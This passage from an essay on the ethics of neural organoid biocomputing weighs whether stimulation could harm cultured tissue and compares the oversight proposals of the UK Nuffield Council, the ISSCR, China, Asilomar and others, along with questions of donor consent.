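Expected harm is roughly the probability that the tissue is sentient multiplied by how bad the experience is, how long it lasts and how many organoids have it. Nobody knows that probability, but it has little effect on the comparison because both groups use the same tissue, which makes it about the same for each. The processors receive random pulses for 40 times as long as the other assembloids have seizures, so the company's project has the greater expected harm unless an hour of seizures is more than 40 times as bad as an hour of random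 pulses. It might be, since a seizure could be terrible and the pulses might not be unpleasant at all. Even then, the company would have to explain why it needed tissue with a brainstem.

The probabilities may also not be exactly equal. Processors interact with an environment, which Croxford and Bayne consider important for consciousness and which could put the processors in Koplin and Savulescu's most restrictive tier. That would count further against the company.

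Medical research doesn't automatically meet the conditions. The 2013 microcephaly discovery didn't require an organoid that slept and woke, so a similar study that used one would probably fail the condition about alternatives. A commercial processor could also meet the conditions. Spichak reports that scientists already use such platforms to test how experimental drugs affect learning in organoids. If the company rented its assembloids to the hospital group for the epilepsy study, the benefits would be the same as before.

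The test therefore has to apply to each project, whoever owns the hardware. That would be difficult for a rental service like FinalSpark's, because its users don't have to say what they plan to do with the organoids. This particular problem doesn't arise for the machines on sale today, because neither flat cultures nor present organoids meet Birch's rule.

### Whether random pulses could be a harm

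*Playing Brains* makes the most direct case that negative feedback might hurt. It relies on Mark Solms's theory, in which a rise in uncertainty feels unpleasant and a fall feels pleasant. If a conscious culture worked this way, the random pulses after a miss would be unpleasant because they are unpredictable.

The paper then considers four conditions for suffering proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating artificial systems that might suffer. The system must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own. It must have preferences whose frustration feels bad. And it must be unable to distance itself from that feeling in the way a person can by recognising that a fear is irrational.

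*Playing Brains* concludes that the DishBrain experiment gives no clear evidence of suffering but doesn't rule it out. It recommends strict limits on the number and type of neurons in such research, its uses and its duration, until there is more agreement about consciousness.

The argument is weakest on the self-model. The paper suggests that DishBrain might have a basic one because it adapts to a changing environment, but this is weak evidence, since noise-cancelling headphones also adapt. The step from uncertainty to bad feeling is also doubtful, since people enjoy jokes and card games partly because they can't predict them. Solms's theory fits the Pong cultures poorly because missing the ball didn't deprive them of food.

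In the Pong experiments, silence after a miss scored higher than random pulses on the experimenters' corrected measure of surprise. If surprise were unpleasant, silence might have been worse than the pulses.

Pulses could hurt in a more familiar way if the tissue contained the right circuits. Birch argues that an organoid could feel pain without a body to injure, because phantom limb pain shows that the brain's pain mechanisms can become active without an injury. An organoid might develop similar mechanisms, and something in its environment could set them off unpredictably. Random stimulation would be an obvious trigger in an assembloid that combined a pain pathway with a working brainstem. The flat layer of cortical neurons in a CL1 has neither, so there is little reason to think that the pulses cause it pain.

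For a sentience candidate, the risk would be serious enough to justify changing the feedback, but it isn't clear what to change it to. As Kataoka and colleagues point out, researchers can't easily reduce suffering they have no way to measure. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation, so silence may not be better than noise, even though it seems gentler. An anaesthetic would probably stop the learning along with any pain. Weaker and shorter pulses are more promising, and a company could test cultures that aren't candidates to find out how far it can reduce the pulses before learning stops. It could also leave the brainstem and pain pathway out of its processors, since none of the tasks that cultures have learned so far needed either.

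## Rules in force and oversight that has been proposed

A company that trained neural tissue with harsher pulses than necessary would probably break no law. Existing rules mostly concern where the cells came from and whether an animal is involved. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics compared the UK with Germany, the United States and China for its May 2026 report and found organoid-specific guidance only in China.

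### Why the Human Tissue Act doesn't apply

The Human Tissue Act 2004 governs the use of human tissue in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament passed it after scandals in which hospitals had kept patients' organs without proper consent. It covers "relevant material", defined as material other than eggs and sperm that consists of or includes human cells. The Act excludes material created outside the human body, such as organoids, even though they consist of human cells. In 2004 that exclusion affected little that anyone would have called brain tissue. Scientists did not reprogram adult human cells until 2007 or describe neural organoids under that name until 2013.

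The effect is easiest to see by following one skin sample:

1. A clinic takes the skin. The Act applies, so the donor has to consent to its use in research, and the Human Tissue Authority licenses the places that store it.
2. A laboratory reprograms the cells into a line of stem cells. The Act stops applying, because the laboratory made the line outside the body.
3. The laboratory grows an organoid from the line. No regulator has authority over it.
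4. If researchers implant the organoid in a mouse, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 applies. The establishment, the researcher and the project each need a licence, and an animal welfare body has to review the project first.
5. If researchers connect the organoid to a computer instead, they need no licence.

Cells from embryos get more scrutiny than cells from skin or blood. UK embryo law applies until a laboratory takes the embryo apart to make a cell line, and the UK Stem Cell Bank then keeps a sample of every line made in the country. A steering committee checks each project that asks the bank for cells, but the bank is not a statutory regulator and its code of practice is voluntary. Nobody has to deposit lines made from skin or blood. Two organoids with the same structure and activity could therefore get different amounts of review, for reasons unrelated to what either might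 feel.

University ethics committees, tissue banks and funders make most of the decisions. Some of the people responsible told the Nuffield Council that they don't always feel confident making them. Patent law is clearer, and lets an inventor patent an organoid made from reprogrammed cells if it meets the usual tests, such as being new and having an industrial use. A company can therefore own an invention based on living human neural tissue without having needed anyone's approval for what it does with the tissue.

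### The international guidelines

Scientists in many countries follow the *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. The guidelines sort research into categories by how much review it needs, and prohibit some of it. The current version is from 2025, but that update changed only the sections on embryo models, which are stem cell structures that imitate an early embryo, so the advice on organoids dates from 2021.

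That advice puts most research on organoids in a dish in Category 1A, which is exempt from specialised review. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) instead describes the requirement as reporting without mandatory review. Under either description, no specialist committee has to approve the work, however complex the organoid. The society chose this category because it saw no evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids, but it told researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer and as laboratories join several together.

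By 2025 one group had joined four organoids into an assembloid that models a pain pathway, and another had kept organoids alive for five years. In its 2025 update, the ISSCR asks that every three-dimensional embryo model have a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. It could ask the same of complex assembloids. But it has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and some scientists at the Asilomar meeting doubted that questions about sentience fall within its expertise.

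The guidelines are not law, but universities use them in local review, some funders make compliance a condition of a grant, and journals check that papers follow them. A company that pays for its own research and doesn't publish can ignore them.

### The United States, Germany and China

In the United States, oversight depends largely on who funds the research. Federal funding rules restrict research that creates or destroys embryos, and the National Institutes of Health funds work on embryonic stem cells only if it uses approved cell lines. Organoids made from reprogrammed skin or blood cells are largely unregulated at the federal level. Privately funded laboratories have even more freedom, subject to state law.

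Three kinds of committee may review organoid research at an American university. An institutional review board protects the people who donate cells, and an animal care committee reviews experiments on animals. Some universities also have a stem cell research oversight committee, which can consider the tissue itself. If a researcher buys an existing cell line and grows organoids in a dish, the first two committees may have little to review, because the project involves no new donor and no animal. At a university without the third committee, quite possibly nobody would consider whether the tissue could become sentient.

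Germany's strict embryo laws allow researchers to use embryonic stem cell lines only if they import them and the lines were made before 1 May 2007. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal public health agency, decides on each project with advice from an ethics commission. These restrictions don't apply to reprogrammed adult cells. In 2023 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, judged that existing rules were adequate for organoids in a dish. It recommended continued monitoring and specialised ethical review when researchers implant organoids in animals' brains.

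China's *Human Organoid Research Ethical Guidelines* come closest to dealing with the organoid itself. A subcommittee of the national science ethics committee issued them in April 2025. They cover all organoids, with particular emphasis on neural ones. They recommend ethics committees with relevant expertise, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and fresh consent from donors when research takes an unexpected direction. They also recommend that researchers monitor neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, using electrical recordings and other biological markers. Long and Han call the guidelines pioneering in a 2026 review.

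An English commentary on the guidelines notes that they set no numerical thresholds. A laboratory can record an organoid's activity every day and still not know which result should make it stop the experiment. Thresholds would be hard to set, because even the complexity index that separates conscious from unconscious patients has no validated cut-off for tissue in a dish. Regular recordings would still be useful, since later scientists could check them if a better test appeared.

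### Early proposals

In 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study of neural organoids, transplants and animals with human cells. The Academies considered organoids extremely unlikely to be conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and advised revisiting the question as organoids became more complex. But no one is permanently responsible for doing so. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report points out that the Academies produce such studies only when someone pays for them and may never write another on organoids.

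In 2023 the founders of organoid intelligence published the Baltimore Declaration, which calls on scientists to explore biocomputing with brain organoids and to deal with its ethical implications as they go. Their research programme proposes "embedded ethics", in which ethicists, scientists and members of the public examine problems during a project and feed their conclusions back into it. An ethicist attends Thomas Hartung's laboratory meetings and could do this there.

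An ethicist who works within the research team can raise a problem before anyone has spent a year on the experiment, which a committee that reads a finished application can't do. But the ethicist isn't independent of the people who want the project to succeed and usually has no power to stop it, so embedded ethics is better as an addition to outside review than as a replacement.

Funders have more leverage because they can require teams to include ethical work and withhold money from those that don't. In August 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced $14 million for bioengineered systems and "ethical biocomputing research". Such requirements affect only teams that want the money, and a company with private investors may not need it.

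### A standing international process

In November 2025 the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely and 15 others published an article in *Science* about how the world should oversee research on organoids and assembloids. They argued that occasional reports couldn't keep up with the field and called for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" it. Pașca has a stake in such oversight because his laboratory made the pain-pathway assembloid.

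That month Pașca and Greely brought 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers to Asilomar in California. Scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, mainly to prevent the release of dangerous ones. The 2025 meeting dealt with concerns that are harder to measure, such as the welfare of the tissue and what donors would accept.

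The participants did not agree on an organisation to do the work, but seven working groups listed similar tasks for it. It would monitor publications, conferences and funding, write practical guidance, advise local committees on difficult cases and bring the parties together regularly. One group noted that there was "no central repository" of neural organoid research, so nobody knew how much was going on.

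Some participants wanted "review triggers", meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethical review. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience, and looking for sustained rhythms or signs that the tissue represents its own internal states. The report leaves the thresholds to later academic work. It notes that organoids can now contain one to two million neurons. However, a trigger based on size alone would miss a small assembloid with a working brainstem.

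Most groups preferred guidance to binding regulation. They worried that a slow or burdensome system would lose scientists' support, and patient advocates said they did not want research to slow down. Guidance could still have some force if journals asked for proof of ethical review, funders made compliance a condition of grants, and professional societies expected it of members. The report acknowledges that these incentives have not been worked out in detail.

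The case for a permanent oversight body is stronger than the case for any particular form of it. After 2015, several organisations published often overlapping advice on editing the genes of human embryos, and most then moved on to other topics. Organoids are likely to stay in use for decades, so brief attention would be even less adequate for them. A permanent body would need long-term funding, however, and the Dana Foundation (2026), in a shorter report with the same title, says funders should commit for five to ten years. Worldview Studio, the firm that organised the meeting, has outlined a two- to three-year process to produce draft guidelines and a way to monitor the field.

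In September 2026, Pașca's group reported that human cortical organoids had grown extensively in mice and connected with the animals' nervous systems. Montojo (2026) says in *From Principles to Practice* that this makes it more urgent to know when a study needs expertise that an ordinary review committee lacks. Montojo is president of the Dana Foundation, which helped fund both the Asilomar meeting and the 2021 study. Some committee members are getting training. On 21 October, the European research ethics project CHANGER held a session on organoids for ethics experts, according to its *Material available* (2026), although the practical exercise was about embryo models.

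### The Nuffield Council's report

The Nuffield Council found that neural organoids, which it regards as models of brain tissue rather than brains, lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It knew of no other evidence that they needed legal protection. It therefore considered legislation premature and disproportionate, but said the government should keep the matter under review.

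The report also argues that organoid science moves faster than Parliament, so an act written for today's organoids could be out of date soon after it passed. Legislating too early might restrict harmless research, while waiting too long might lead to a rushed law after a scandal. The council would prefer the government to prepare flexible rules that could cover several new biotechnologies and be used if the evidence changes.

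Until then, it wants a framework for recognising sentience candidates, a term it takes from Jonathan Birch. It suggests three kinds of factor to consider:

- **The tissue:** whether its complexity is comparable to that of humans or legally protected animals.
- **The set-up:** whether it is connected to a body or computer that lets it interact with its surroundings, or implanted in an animal at a sensitive stage of development.
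- **The aim:** whether researchers are trying to reproduce pain responses, for example, or improve an animal's mental abilities.

The framework would prompt further ethical review of a project with such features, which the council says could be mandatory, but the project would not have to stop. The framework is broader than Birch's brainstem rule and has the advantage that a committee can assess the set-up and the aim before anyone grows the tissue. But the council leaves it to the people who write the guidance to decide how many factors are enough and how to weigh them.

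The Nuffield Council makes nine recommendations:

1. The government should work out options for regulating emerging biotechnologies flexibly.
2. An alliance of tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and neuroscientists should write guidance on organoid research, including a shared definition of sentience and a list of features that may indicate it.
3. Tissue banks should refuse overseas projects that would break UK law or fall short of accepted UK ethical standards.
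4. Funders should pay for research into what the British public thinks, including any limits people would set.
5. Research institutions, including companies, should keep a record of every neural organoid project.
6. Tissue banks, institutions, funders and regulators should discuss how to collect this information centrally.
7. The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals.
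8. Institutions and tissue banks should revise their consent forms and mention neural organoids where such a use is foreseeable.
9. Scientists and journal editors should use standard terms and follow the national agreement on research integrity.

The fifth and sixth matter because the argument for delaying legislation assumes that somebody will notice when organoids become complex enough to need it, and at present nobody in the UK has an overview of the research. The sixth is only a call for discussion, because it isn't clear who would run a national register and, without a law, nobody could be forced to contribute. If few companies volunteered their records, the government might learn about a significant advance from a press release.

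The second recommendation has made the most progress. On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced that it would lead a UK stakeholder alliance on neural organoid research (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). Members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the British Neuroscience Association. They will probably focus on consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for organoids. They will also consider organoids combined with computers, so the guidance could apply to biocomputing.

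### How the proposals compare

| Rules or proposal | What would trigger review | Who would review | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines, organoid advice from 2021 | Nothing, for most organoids in a dish | Ordinary local committees | Voluntary, unless a funder, university or journal insists |
| National Academies, 2021 | Greater complexity, as a reason to reconsider the rules | Existing committees | Advice |
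| Embedded ethics, 2023 | Nothing, because ethical discussion runs throughout the project | Ethicists, scientists and members of the public | Voluntary |
| National Science Foundation, 2024 | An application for money | The funder | Only through the terms of a grant |
| China's guidelines, 2025 | Organoid research in general, with monitoring for signs of consciousness | Specialised ethics committees | National guidance without numerical limits |
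| Asilomar meeting, 2025 | A combination of size, complexity and function, not yet defined | Local committees, with advice from an international body | Advice, with possible pressure from funders and journals |
| Nuffield Council, 2026 | Features of the tissue, set-up or aim | Ethics committees using the alliance's guidance | Guidance, with a law possible later |

Nearly all of these rules and proposals depend on a researcher belonging to an institution, applying for a grant or wanting to publish in a journal, and many customers of biocomputing companies do none of those things.

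### Renting neurons from another country

Suppose a doctoral student at a British university, an employee of a start-up and an independent programmer each rent the same kind of organoid from FinalSpark for a month and send it the same pulses. If the university adopts the Nuffield Council's fifth recommendation, it will have a record of the student's project. The start-up should keep a record too, but it would be reporting to itself. The programmer has no institution to keep one. FinalSpark doesn't require any of them to disclose what they are doing.

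The council's third recommendation would stop a British tissue bank from sending cells to a foreign laboratory for a purpose that the UK wouldn't allow. It wouldn't apply to someone in London who uses a rental service to stimulate tissue in Vevey or Melbourne remotely, because no cells cross the border.

It would make more sense to give the duty to the company that keeps the tissue, because it deals with every user and its equipment delivers every pulse. At the UK Stem Cell Bank, a committee reviews a project before the bank releases any cells. A rental company could similarly ask customers for their purpose and have an outside committee approve a type of tissue and a range of stimulation. Projects within those limits could start at once, while others would need a separate review. Customers could lie about their purpose, but the company could check what they had done from a log of the pulses.

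A committee could read applications in confidence, as ethics committees already do with commercial drug trials, if companies object that their customers want to keep their ideas secret. Cost is also a fair concern while the tissue is so unlikely to be sentient. For present systems, a short form and a log would probably be enough, and the company would then have a procedure before it offered anything more complex.

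It is unclear whether the council's three factors call for extra review of the machines now on sale. The tissue is simple and most customers aren't trying to reproduce pain, but every closed-loop system lets the tissue interact with a simulated environment. The factors could mean that this interaction alone requires extra review, which would cover every experiment in which tissue plays Pong, or that it does so only when the tissue is also complex, which would cover no current system. The second reading fits the evidence better, and the alliance could reduce confusion among companies and committees by confirming it.

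The flat cultures in Cortical Labs' machines may fall outside the guidance because they aren't organoids. A rule about sentience could reasonably exclude them, since they are weaker candidates for sentience than organoids. But a rule about consent should cover them, because a donor who objects to a company renting out their neurons is unlikely to care whether the neurons were grown in a flat culture or an organoid.

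### What donors agreed to

Donors usually give generic consent, which allows many kinds of future research without naming them. A tissue bank might tell donors that it may use their sample "to create cell lines". Tiered consent lets donors choose which kinds of use to allow. With dynamic consent, researchers stay in touch with donors, who can change their choices as new uses appear.

Cell lines can last long enough to be used in ways their donors did not expect. Someone who gave skin for medical research in 2010, three years before the first neural organoids, could hardly have foreseen a service that rents neurons by the month. Donors can in theory withdraw consent, but a laboratory may be unable to act on this once it has made a cell line and sent it to others. Donors are also hard to trace because laboratories don't routinely keep the information needed, even though the cells carry the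 donor's genes.

Participants in the 2025 Asilomar Conference thought biocomputing might trouble some people who would support medical research. Donors could have religious objections to human–machine hybrids or feel that computing is an undignified use of human brain tissue. In an American study that the Nuffield Council cites, some people felt that donors remained connected to organoids grown from their cells. Scientists don't think an organoid inherits a donor's memories, but people may refuse to donate even if their reasons are scientifically mistaken.

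The evidence about what donors want is mixed. In a public consultation across several European countries, most participants preferred some limits on broad consent. In a British exercise in 2017, some people thought tiered or dynamic consent could discourage them from taking part, and others may not want a laboratory to keep contacting them. The Asilomar participants reached no consensus on the best approach.

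Biocomputing is easier to deal with than most new uses of donated cells because it can now be foreseen. A consent form could have a separate box for commercial computing, which would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require anyone to contact donors again. Its wording should include "neurons" as well as "organoids", so that it covers flat cultures too. If few people ticked the box, companies would learn something important about public attitudes. For older cell lines whose consent forms don't mention computing, a tissue bank could refuse commercial requests, or at least ask an ethics committee first.

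### Companies outside university review

The Nuffield Council notes that more organoid research is moving into the private sector, which may have no established system of ethical review. It wants the new guidance to be useful to companies, but its suggested list of alliance members includes none. Caution is justified because a company could try to weaken rules that would cost it money. But companies know what their machines can record and which limits their software could enforce, so the alliance could take evidence from them without giving them a vote.

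Companies can also arrange their own scrutiny. Brett Kagan and others at Cortical Labs have written about the ethics of their field with outside academics. Such papers can improve the debate, but they don't replace a committee that examines a particular product and can refuse it. A company could help show good practice by publishing the names of an independent committee's members, the projects the committee had turned down and what cell donors had agreed to.

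Without a law, outsiders can still pressure a company in a few ways. Journals can demand proof of ethical review, which matters to a firm like Cortical Labs that publishes its experiments, but not to a customer who only wants a working program. Universities can refuse to let staff use a service that has no review process. Tissue banks could write conditions into their supply contracts, such as a ban on adding brainstem tissue without independent approval. These contracts would bind even a company that published nothing and took no public money, though a company could avoid them by recruiting its own donors.
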